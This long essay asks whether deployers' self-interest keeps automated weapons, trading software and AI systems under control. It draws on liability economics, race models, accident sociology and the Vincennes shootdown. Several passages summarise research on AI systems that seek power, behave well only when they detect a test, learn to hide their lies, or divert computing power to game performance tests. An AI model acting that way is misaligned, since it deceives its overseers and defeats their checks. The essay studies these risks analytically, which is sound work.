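# Organizations that fielded automated systems they could not fully control: the historical record

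## The argument that self-interest keeps machines under control

For decades, armed forces and companies have used machines that act without a person choosing each step. Air-defence systems pick out incoming missiles and fire on them, trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone can follow, and airliner software moves the tail without a command from the pilot. Self-driving cars and general-purpose AI models are more recent examples. Such machines have sometimes done things their owners did not want. Explaining why an organization would field a machine that might do this requires looking at institutions as much as engineering.

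According to the common self-interest argument, organizations will largely keep their machines controllable, whether or not anyone forces them to, because they suffer when they lose control. A company whose product runs out of control loses customers and pays damages, and an army whose weapons run out of control loses its own soldiers. The argument is about deployers, the organizations that decide to put a system into use. A deployer may have bought the system from its builder and may leave the daily running of it to somebody else. Because the argument predicts how organizations behave, their behaviour so far is evidence about it.

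### Who makes the argument

The argument's best-known recent advocate is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023. At a press event in Paris that June, he granted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but said that they would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Earlier that year, he wrote on Twitter that the worst that could happen was that engineers would find no good way to make such machines safe and would then not deploy them.

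Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the commercial case much further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect people to stay in charge of advanced AI mainly because markets will reward it: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They argue that organizations don't trust an untried system with consequential decisions, so a machine must first prove itself on small ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal, and its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything larger.

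This reasoning depends on bad behaviour showing up early and on a small scale. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that merely annoying machines will arrive well before belligerent ones, and concluded that people would see new security risks coming. But he also worried about robots and AI systems that act directly on the physical world, because they are vulnerable to "class breaks", flaws that expose every copy of a system at once. Such a flaw might give very little small-scale warning.

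Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their prediction more than its one-line form suggests. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They also accept that companies have often raced each other to the bottom on safety. Their examples include steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, where firms could push the cost of accidents onto workers and customers who had no good way to judge the danger. They say regulation solved this by making the firms pay, and they want safety regulation to fill whatever gaps the market leaves in AI. In their view, the market has favoured careful self-driving car companies, but market forces were arguably not enough for social media, because it is far harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. They also allow that a deployer might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy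 would be little consolation. Their forecast is therefore that self-interest backed by law will usually be enough in civilian life, which is a different and considerably more plausible claim than the bare argument.

People who study weapons policy make the military version of this argument. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, described it in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), before he oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons. Those less worried about such weapons, he wrote, argue that militaries are "unlikely to deploy inherently unpredictable weapons" that would do the job worse than the ones they have. Horowitz came close to agreeing in the case of individual munitions. He thought militaries would let a machine choose the targets only if the result was demonstrably better. Ten years later, he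 put the point more bluntly to the podcast host Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He said that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, and that commanders whose lives depend on them are "strongly incentivized to get it right."

Part of this is true by definition, as Horowitz says, because a weapon that is unsafe or unreliable does not work well. Commanders therefore want safe weapons, but they may not be able to tell in advance which ones will turn out to be unsafe, and a weapon might work well on nearly every day of its service and go badly wrong on one. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, thinks this second pattern is typical. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) argues that an autonomous system may outperform people under normal conditions and still fail badly in circumstances beyond its programming.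 Scharre advises militaries to weigh that risk against military usefulness and the disadvantage of keeping a person in the process, and does not conclude that they will refuse such weapons. His advice treats control as one of several goods, which a commander might trade away for others.

### Two versions of the claim

These writers defend two versions of the self-interest argument. According to the strong version, organizations will not field systems they cannot control. According to the weak version, they may field some, but failures will then lead them to correct or withdraw those systems.

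LeCun has made both the strong version of this argument, "You just don't build it", and a weaker one. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (Leong, 2023) reproduces remarks in which he describes a process of "iterative refinement", as with cars and aeroplanes, where getting things slightly wrong may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. He has continued to argue this since leaving Meta. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he answered fears about AI and security by saying that email brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those too.

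Aviation is LeCun's favourite comparison, and it shows how much the two versions of the argument differ. In TIME's interview with him, *Yann LeCun*, he ridiculed the idea that anyone in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests, and put a thousand people aboard. The magazine's editors added a note that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers over the years. This is consistent with the weak version, since airliners did become very safe, but it shows that the weak version allows for many deaths. The weak version also works only where each failure leaves someone in a position to learn from it. It is therefore much easier to defend than the strong version, but much less reassuring.

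### What control means

Scharre defines control as two abilities. An operator must be able to predict how the system will behave in the setting where it works, including the conditions under which it will fail, and must be able to take corrective action when it does fail. The second combines several abilities, and an operator can have some without the others, so it helps to divide control into four: predicting what a system will do, seeing what it is doing, stopping it in time, and correcting it afterwards. An operator may watch a fault unfold and have no time to act, or stop the machine promptly and not know what to repair. LeCun's off switch lets an operator stop the system, but it is useful only to someone who has already seen that something is wrong.

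How much control a person has at any moment depends on the form of supervision. With a person in the loop, the machine waits for approval before each action. With a person on the loop, the machine keeps acting unless the person halts it. Schneider described moving from the first towards the second on his own computer, where he used an AI assistant that writes and runs software. It asked his permission before each step, which he gave by pressing the 2 key. After pressing it a great many times, he searched online for a way to stop, found a setting that skips the requests, and turned it on. He is now on the loop only while he watches the screen, and is out of it altogether when he leaves for lunch. He found the new arrangement far more efficient and reported no trouble so far.

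The case is trivial, but the incentive is general. Narayanan and Kapoor regard human approval of every action as an extreme form of oversight that gives up most of the benefit of automation. The person either approves actions without scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor, so even on their optimistic account, competition weakens the tightest kind of control. They put their hopes in methods between the extremes, such as audits, monitoring that calls in a person when behaviour departs from the norm, and circuit breakers that halt a system at a preset threshold.

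Military operators face higher stakes and have less time to act. Many warships carry rapid-fire guns to defend against missiles, and an operator normally picks the targets. Horowitz explains that when too many threats arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the computer selects targets and fires, with an override switch to stop it. The crew then goes from choosing targets to supervising the computer when it has the least attention to spare for checking it.

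The delay matters so much because, in Scharre's account of risk, the damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. A weapon that needs approval for each shot may make one bad shot, but an autonomous one could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. If other weapons of the same type share the flaw, they may all fail together.

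### The four conditions

For self-interest alone to keep an organization from using a system that will sometimes escape its control, or to make it repair the system after a failure, four conditions must hold. The organization must know how the system fails, bear the consequences of failure, be able to correct or stop the system, and not gain more by using it anyway. Any of these conditions can fail even when the organization is as self-interested as the argument assumes.

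Knowledge of a system's faults is perhaps the hardest condition to secure. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the inputs used to train it was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing it could draw on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Epic had good reason to want an accurate product but did not know that this one was inaccurate. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns of the same problem in weapons, giving the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Such systems are hard for their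 operators to understand or audit, and failures may go undetected in use.

A deployer that knows about a fault may still leave it alone if the harm falls on someone else. This happened in the steamboat and mining industries that Narayanan and Kapoor list, and it is why they want regulation. Even when a military has a strong interest in control, the person making the decision can have a weak one. Horowitz told Schneider that the training, procedures and incentives that discipline soldiers in the field do not necessarily apply to senior leaders, and he worries more about senior officials trusting AI advice than about drone swarms.

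Operators may have no way to correct or stop a system once it is running. Horowitz describes radar-hunting missiles, in service since the 1980s, that switch on a seeker after launch and destroy whatever radar they detect, with no human supervision. Their users accept this because they think they can predict the missile's behavior well enough beforehand. Nearly all their control depends on that prediction, and if it is wrong, they cannot act on the error until after the strike.

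Finally, the gain from fielding a poorly controlled system may exceed the expected loss. Russian jamming often cuts the link between Ukrainian pilots and their attack drones, and some of the drones can now fly the last kilometre on their own, using software that recognizes permitted targets. Users may prefer a drone they can't recall during that kilometre to one that misses, so a deployer can value control highly and still give some of it up.

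### Mistakes and accepted risks

An organization that fields a machine it cannot fully control may have misjudged its own interest, believing the system safer or more useful than it was. Or it may have understood the danger well enough and decided that accepting it was in its interest. Better testing and more candid engineers might have changed the mind of an organization that misjudged, but one that knowingly accepted the risk would need different incentives.

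Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people tend to overrate a technology early in its life. Overconfidence leads to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, despite contrary evidence. After disappointments people may trust the technology too little, and with experience their expectations become more accurate. Organizations in the overconfident stage therefore misjudge how reliable their systems are. Horowitz also argues that a nuclear-armed state's interest in automation will depend on how sure it is that its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. A state that doubts this, and he suggests North Korea or even Pakistan, might be tempted by automation that is faster but less reliable. Such a state could accept the risk knowingly. Horowitz says the evidence on AI in nuclear forces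 is still too thin to test these ideas.

Governments sometimes announce that they are accepting the risk. A set of memoranda dated 9 January 2026 committed the US military to adopting AI at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth telling commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (an imperfect match between what an AI system does and what its users intend). Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the policy measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) attributes the pressure to move quickly to competition with capable adversaries, above all China, which leads planners to treat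 speed as necessary for survival.

The memorandum is evidence against the assumption that a military will always put control first, though it only states priorities and does not show that any particular weapon is beyond control. It also shows how the two explanations can overlap, since an official who accepts a risk because a rival seems about to pull ahead may be wrong about the rival.

### What would count as evidence

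Taken literally, the strong version of the argument is disproved by one well-documented case of an organization fielding a system that it could not predict, observe, stop or correct in circumstances that were likely to arise. Few of its defenders mean it that literally, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are describing a median outcome. Testing the strong version as a claim about what usually happens requires counts of how many doubtful systems organizations considered and how many they held back. The strongest evidence for it would be a decision, made before any accident and without an outside order, to withhold a profitable or militarily useful system because nobody could control it.

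The best test of the weak version is what a deployer does after a failure. Promptly repairing or withdrawing the system supports it, provided the same fault does not recur. Carrying on unchanged after learning of a fault counts against it, as does a second accident from the same cause. It also matters who prompted the correction. If a regulator grounded the machine, self-interest may have worked only because the law penalized failure. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but the bare argument does not assume legal penalties.

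Accident records alone are not enough to decide between these possibilities. They leave out the systems that organizations shelved and the ones that ran without trouble, so they cannot be used to work out how often systems failed or how often organizations held back. Scharre argues that failures in complex systems may be unlikely at any given time but are inevitable over a long enough period, so a few years without an accident may mean only that the system has seen little use. A reconstruction of a machine's last minutes may also not show what the owner believed when buying it, or who the owner expected would pay for an accident. Those facts are needed to tell a mistake from an accepted risk, and they are more likely to turn up in test reports, internal memoranda and sworn testimony than in the wreckage.

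## Theory: when a self-interested deployer accepts weak control

A firm can act in its own interest and still field a machine it ought to have repaired. Suppose a company is about to release an automated system with a known fault. If the system fails, it will do $10 billion of harm to other people, but the company has only $1 billion in assets, so a court could take no more than that. Its engineers can repair the fault, which would cut the chance of failure from 2% to 0.5%.

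The repair lowers the chance of a failure by 1.5 percentage points. That is worth 150 million dollars to society (1.5% of 10 billion) but only 15 million to the company (1.5% of 1 billion), because 1 billion is the most the company can lose. If the repair would delay the launch and cost 50 million in lost sales, even a careful, well-informed company does better to skip it, although society would gain a net 100 million from the repair. Society's gain is probably larger than that, since some of the lost customers would buy later or from somebody else.

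### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they do

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes the general case. Lawyers call a person "judgment proof" if they cannot pay the full damages a court awards. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would create $100,000 of liability the same as one that would create $30,000.

Let *x* be the amount an injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, *L* the harm an accident does and *y* the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. When *y* is smaller than *L*, an injurer who considers only average outcomes and must pay for any accident will minimize *x + p(x)y* instead. Such an injurer spends too little, because each dollar of care reduces its expected payments by less than it reduces the expected harm. Shavell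 shows that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all, and that care then rises with assets. The company in the example would make the repair once it had more than about 3.3 billion dollars to lose, well short of the 10 billion it might owe.

Limited assets also lead firms into activities they should have avoided altogether. Suppose the faulty system would earn the company 120 million dollars. If the company releases it without the repair, it expects to make 100 million after allowing for a 2% chance of losing everything, but society is 80 million worse off. If it makes the repair first, the company gains 65 million and society gains 20 million. The company therefore skips the repair, even though that is the only option worse for society than having no product. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with 100 million dollars in assets building a nuclear plant that could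 do billions in damage.

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any accident, while under a negligence rule, an injurer who took proper care pays nothing. Negligence therefore gives a stronger incentive to take care. If courts regarded the repair as proper care, the company would make it with only 2.5 billion dollars at stake, but with 1 billion it would still prefer a 2% chance of ruin to a certain cost of 50 million.

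The model fits armies less directly because they do not go bankrupt, though an official who approves a dangerous weapon can lose little more than a career.

### When the firm misjudges the risk

Now suppose the company underestimates the chance of failure, believing it is 0.1% when it is really 2%, but correctly expects the repair to remove three quarters of the risk. The table shows the value of the repair, in millions of dollars, to a company that can lose at most $1 billion and to one that would have to pay for all the harm.

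| | Believes the chance is 2% | Believes the chance is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Can lose 1 billion | 15 | 0.75 |
| Can lose 10 billion | 150 | 7.5 |

The repair costs $50 million, so the company makes it only if it knows the true odds and would have to pay for all the harm. A company that believes the 0.1% figure would not make the repair even if it had to pay in full, because it would expect a benefit of only $7.5 million. It would have to face a loss of about $67 billion before it thought the repair worthwhile. A company that knows the true odds but can lose only $1 billion would not make the repair either.

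The cost of the repair also matters, and it usually rises as a project goes on. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has traced some military accidents to waterfall development, in which users test software only after major changes have become expensive.

### Rivals

A competitor can make delay more expensive. If customers switch to a rival during the repair, the company might lose 200 million dollars in sales instead of 50 million. Those customers still get a product, so society loses much less than the company does. But even a company that knew the odds and expected to pay for all the harm would skip the repair, because the benefit to it is only 150 million.

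*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the most extreme kind of competition, in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

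Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*. Winning is worth *s × e* more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is *εse/µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε/n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s = µ/(en)*, or complete safety if that exceeds 1. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If every team knows everyone's capability, the risks rise to 67% and 83%, because a leader with a rival close behind has more reason to reduce safety.

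This failure differs from the one Shavell describes. The winning team suffers the disaster along with everyone else and knows the odds exactly, but accepts them because caution might let somebody it dislikes win. The risk depends heavily on how bad losing is. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk, though five still run a 60% risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams or merging them.

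Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute the idea that states would want to run such a race. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would let its first owner defeat any other military. A system that powerful would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Informed governments that put survival first would therefore prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected others to. This is a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A reliable way to verify restraint can resolve a trust dilemma, but only if governments recognize the danger. A government that believed the 0.1% figure might see no reason to hold back.

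*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that war pushes states to deploy capable AI agents hastily, especially if moving first brings an advantage. It also suggests the opposite could happen, because a state that fears severe military or political consequences from an error may prefer a slower and more reliable system.

### AI developers and systems they cannot fully trust

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in 2021 why anyone would release an AI agent that would sometimes seek power its owners never meant it to have. He expected self-interest to keep developers from deliberately releasing an obviously disobedient system, since it would be of little use and even reckless developers test their products. He worried instead about a system that did well in testing. Developers cannot test every situation a system will face, particularly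 if they don't understand how it works inside. A sufficiently capable system might also recognize a test and behave well to be released.

Carlsmith therefore expected some developers to deploy such a system because they wrongly thought it safe. Others might suspect it was unsafe and deploy it anyway for profit, for prestige or to keep up with a competitor, perhaps expecting to contain any trouble. He compared the temptation to that of owning chimpanzees cleverer than people, which would design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. Anyone who declined their help would fall behind those who accepted it, and no single decision to use them would add much to the overall danger.

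Open Philanthropy published replies to Carlsmith's argument. Ben Garfinkel thought that developers might find it easy in practice to select AI systems that do not seek power. He had argued earlier, much as Brooks did, that gradual progress would reveal such failures while they were small. An anonymous reviewer suggested that developers may need better control over an AI's decisions to make it more capable. If so, a selfish company would make the repair in the worked example, because the gain in capability would cover its cost. Neel Nanda objected that Carlsmith treated deployment too much as a weighing of costs and benefits and gave too little attention to bias, which if anything is a further reason to worry.

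Carlsmith gave a reason to doubt that small failures will give warning. If a developer punishes an AI system when it is caught lying, the system may learn to tell only lies that escape detection. The developer would then see fewer warnings and mistake this for progress, although the system still lied.

There is some evidence that safety concerns hold organizations back. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as judging the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still use simple, decades-old methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason. They add that regulation often enforces this restraint, so the pattern does not show what deployers would do without it. They also give an example that supports Carlsmith's view. The developers of Microsoft's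 early Bing chatbot apparently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and in long ones its responses went badly wrong.

### Organizations that want to be safe

Economic models treat a company as one person with one set of beliefs. Sociologists who study accidents look inside the organization and disagree about how much safety one can achieve by sincerely wanting it.

Charles Perrow developed the most pessimistic theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators believed the valve was shut, misread the reactor's condition and cut back the emergency cooling water. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw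 and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. Safety devices can make things worse by adding parts that interact with the rest.

Perrow also saw a conflict in how to manage these systems. Unforeseen interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, but fast-moving failures require drilled responses under central control, and an organization can't fully have both. On his account, a deployer that wants to be safe can prevent many ordinary breakdowns, but no amount of spending will remove all risk of a serious accident, so its real choice is whether to run the system at all. A few accident-free years do little to refute this theory or Scharre's similar claim about complex systems.

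At about the same time, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were studying organizations that ran hazardous technology with remarkably few accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organizations trained constantly, used overlapping checks and tended to hand decisions to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. On a carrier's deck, for example, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. These findings are the basis of high-reliability theory, which predicts that a deployer can achieve safety if it wants it enough and keeps paying for it.

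Of the organizational theories, high-reliability theory best supports the self-interest argument, but it is based on organizations chosen for their good records. Those organizations also had years of experience with their equipment, which the first users of a new machine lack. In addition, people are poor at supervising machines that seldom fail. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested high-reliability theory and Perrow's normal accident theory against the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected that history to favour high-reliability theory, but found enough close calls to side largely with Perrow.

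Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how an organization can gradually come to accept more risk. The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring in 1981. They analysed it and decided the remaining safety margin was enough, so flights continued. Each time a shuttle returned safely with worse damage, they widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence as weak, and the manufacturer's managers reversed the advice.

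Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the rules and believed that the shuttle was safe to fly, though pressure to launch had shaped what they took to be normal. She rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. The engineers noticed the small failures and studied them, and became more confident as a result. Her theory therefore predicts that even a deployer that wants to be safe may come to treat its warnings as reassurance, so small failures may not lead to correction.

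Their confidence had some statistical excuse. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. A machine with a 2% chance of failing on each use will get through 24 uses without a failure about 62% of the time, so a clean record of that length gives little evidence about whether the true figure is 2% or 0.1%.

### Greenspan's testimony

The best-known admission that self-interest had failed to control risk came from Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve for more than 18 years and had long argued that markets could regulate themselves better than governments could. On 23 October 2008, during the financial crisis, he told a House committee that he had "made a mistake in presuming that the self-interest of organizations", specifically banks, made them the best protectors of their own shareholders, according to the U.S. Congress hearing record. He said that he had found a flaw in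 his model of how the world works, and he answered "Precisely" when the chairman, Henry Waxman, asked whether this meant that his view of the world had been wrong.

This failure goes beyond the one in Shavell's model, where firms neglect harm to strangers, because Greenspan had expected banks at least to protect their own capital. His written statement, *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan* (2008), gives reasons that closely match the worked example. Lenders and the firms that bundled mortgages into securities thought they were selling them too quickly to put their shareholders' money at risk, so they had no incentive to check loan quality. Their risk models generally used data from only the past two decades, which he called a period of euphoria. Investors' demand for the securities was so strong that lenders lowered their standards to supply more. The firms believed they had little to lose,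 underestimated the chance of losing it, and earned a great deal by carrying on.

Greenspan's testimony is one policymaker's explanation of a crisis for which many people blamed him, and it concerns mortgages rather than automated systems. He also conceded less than people often suppose. He maintained that most derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset, were working well, and that markets had already punished those responsible. Eighteen months later he told the commission investigating the crisis that he had been right 70% of the time (Rooney 2010, *Greenspan*). The testimony is still relevant because he had trusted the self-interest argument more than almost anyone in public office, and the firms had professional risk managers and their own money at stake.

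### Restoring the incentive

Self-interest need not fail, because law and markets can change what a deployer stands to lose. Greenspan himself proposed that firms keep a meaningful share of the securities they create. The Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan defends Fed's handling of subprime mortgage market* reports that he said in 2010 that the best way to prevent crises was to make banks hold more money and collateral. In the worked example, a rule that raised the company's assets above 3.3 billion dollars would be enough to make it repair the system. But Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) restates a point from his earlier work, that such a rule can keep out firms that ought to take part. The repaired system does an expected 50 million dollars of harm, which the company could easily afford, but a rule demanding assets of 10 billion would shut the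 company out.

Compulsory insurance avoids this problem if the insurer can tell whether the company has made the repair. A fair premium to cover the full harm would be 200 million dollars without the repair and 50 million with it, so the company would save 150 million on the premium by spending 50 million on the repair. The company would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because nine tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would otherwise leave to its victims. If the insurer can't tell whether the repair has been made, the premium is the same either way, and Shavell points out that a fully insured company may then take even less care than an uninsured one with its own assets at risk.

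Insurance also helps because the insurer makes its own estimate of the danger. A company that believes the 0.1% figure will still make the repair if the insurer has a more accurate estimate and sets the premium accordingly. Insurers have long records for cars and factories, but they may know no more than the company does about a new kind of machine.

A company's concern for its reputation can lead it to improve control without any government action. If a failure would destroy $3 billion of future business on top of the $1 billion a court could seize, the company would have $4 billion at stake and would make the repair. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected AI developers to restrain themselves to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" and the public and regulatory backlash that would follow. But a backlash harms the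 whole industry, including careful firms, so the company that causes it bears only part of the loss and has less reason to prevent it.

Market prices may also impose some discipline. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing power from useful work to other activities, such as gaming a performance test. As the agents divert more, useful AI work becomes scarcer and firms hire fewer people to work alongside it. Wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable, so agents that care partly about profit divert less. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits every firm at once, and each investor ignores its own small contribution to that risk. The prospect of a disaster makes useful work less rewarding, which encourages more diversion. An economy could therefore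 settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

A government can also require the repair. Shavell notes that how well this works depends on the regulator's ability to write a sensible rule. The requirement also leaves the company paying less than the harm it causes, because even the repaired system imposes 50 million dollars of expected harm on others and costs the company only 5 million in expected liability. Criminal penalties can reach managers who have little to fear from their firm's bankruptcy, though they are costly to impose. Like insurance, a rule helps when the company is misinformed, because the company must make the repair whatever it believes.

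### Possibility and frequency

The example of the company with 1 billion dollars in assets shows that a self-interested deployer could field a system it does not fully control, but the models do not show how many real deployers resemble that company. If the delay cost were 10 million dollars instead of 50 million, the company would choose the repair, and the theory does not establish which figure is typical. The 50% and 80% risks in the race model likewise depend on values of *µ* and *e* that nobody has measured.

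Attempts to supply realistic numbers have so far relied on judgement. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central estimates implied little diversion for now, but their adverse scenarios implied much larger losses. Carlsmith and his reviewers estimated the probability that trustworthy AI systems would be much harder to build than untrustworthy ones that still looked attractive to deploy. Carlsmith put it at 40%, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, at 75%, and the philosopher David Thorstad at 0.1%.

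## Investigations: the Aegis warships Vincennes and Gettysburg

A navy has an unusually strong interest in controlling its weapons because its sailors live beside them and its pilots fly near them. Yet US Navy cruisers equipped with the Aegis combat system shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and one of the Navy's own jets in 2024. The Navy investigated both shootdowns in detail. Because the first killed foreign civilians and the second harmed the Navy itself, comparing them offers a rough check on whether a deployer stays in control when it bears the harm from its own mistakes.

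### What Aegis does and what it leaves to the crew

Aegis links a powerful radar to computers, display screens and missile launchers. It can follow several hundred aircraft and ships at once, and it gives each one a track number. It calculates their course, speed and altitude, shares the results with other ships, and can match targets to weapons. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, notes that Aegis can automate much of the sequence from tracking a target to firing at it.

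In 1988, Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to do so. Operators had to infer the type from the aircraft's behaviour and from IFF (identification friend or foe), radio equipment that sends an aircraft a request for identification and reads the coded reply. A Mode II reply suggested a warplane, because only military aircraft used that mode. A Mode III reply proved little, because both civil and military aircraft used it.

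The cruiser USS Vincennes also had people in the loop, who decided whether to fire. The captain turned a key and a missile supervisor pressed a button to authorize the launch.

### The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655

The Navy was in the Persian Gulf to escort tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987, Iraq attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the Navy afterwards reminded its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. By July 1988, intelligence reports were warning of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used.

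Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the events of 3 July from the ship's data tapes, logs and witnesses in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). That morning, the frigate USS Montgomery saw armed Iranian boats approaching a merchant ship, and a commander sent the Vincennes to help. At about 9:45 local time, the Vincennes's helicopter reported that one group of boats had fired on it. The two warships closed in at high speed and opened fire at 10:13. According to Ding, the Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters.

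Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. Its route led towards the fighting. The Vincennes's radar detected it at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy".

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | Events on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | Several operators examine the track |
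| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14; the forward gun jams |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that the aircraft may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 14 | 12,000 | The captain hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves |
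| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

The military IFF reply almost certainly came from another aircraft. The equipment checked for replies from a set distance that did not change as the selected aircraft moved. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment kept interrogating the airfield after the airliner had gone. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. Aegis's main computers never linked a military reply to the airliner and recorded only its correct civilian code.

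The Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressed to, and Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening to the civil channel.

The Vincennes made a hard turn at 30 knots to bring its remaining gun to bear, which threw books and equipment around the combat information centre, where the crew ran the battle. The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the boats. He relied on an air-defence officer beside him for news of the aircraft, and that officer relied on a crowded voice circuit. About half a minute before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting that the aircraft was descending. He was shouting by the end. Rogers had first heard of the possible threat less than four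 minutes before he decided to fire.

The two missiles killed all 290 people on board. The captain of another frigate, USS Sides, had been watching the aircraft from about 18 miles away and had judged it no threat. Some of his crew thought it was an airliner. Fogarty's published chronology records no message passing either opinion to the Vincennes.

### The Navy's findings

Fogarty found that the airliner had climbed steadily inside its assigned corridor and had never descended. He wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He also thought Rogers had acted prudently on the information he was using, and recommended no discipline for anyone.

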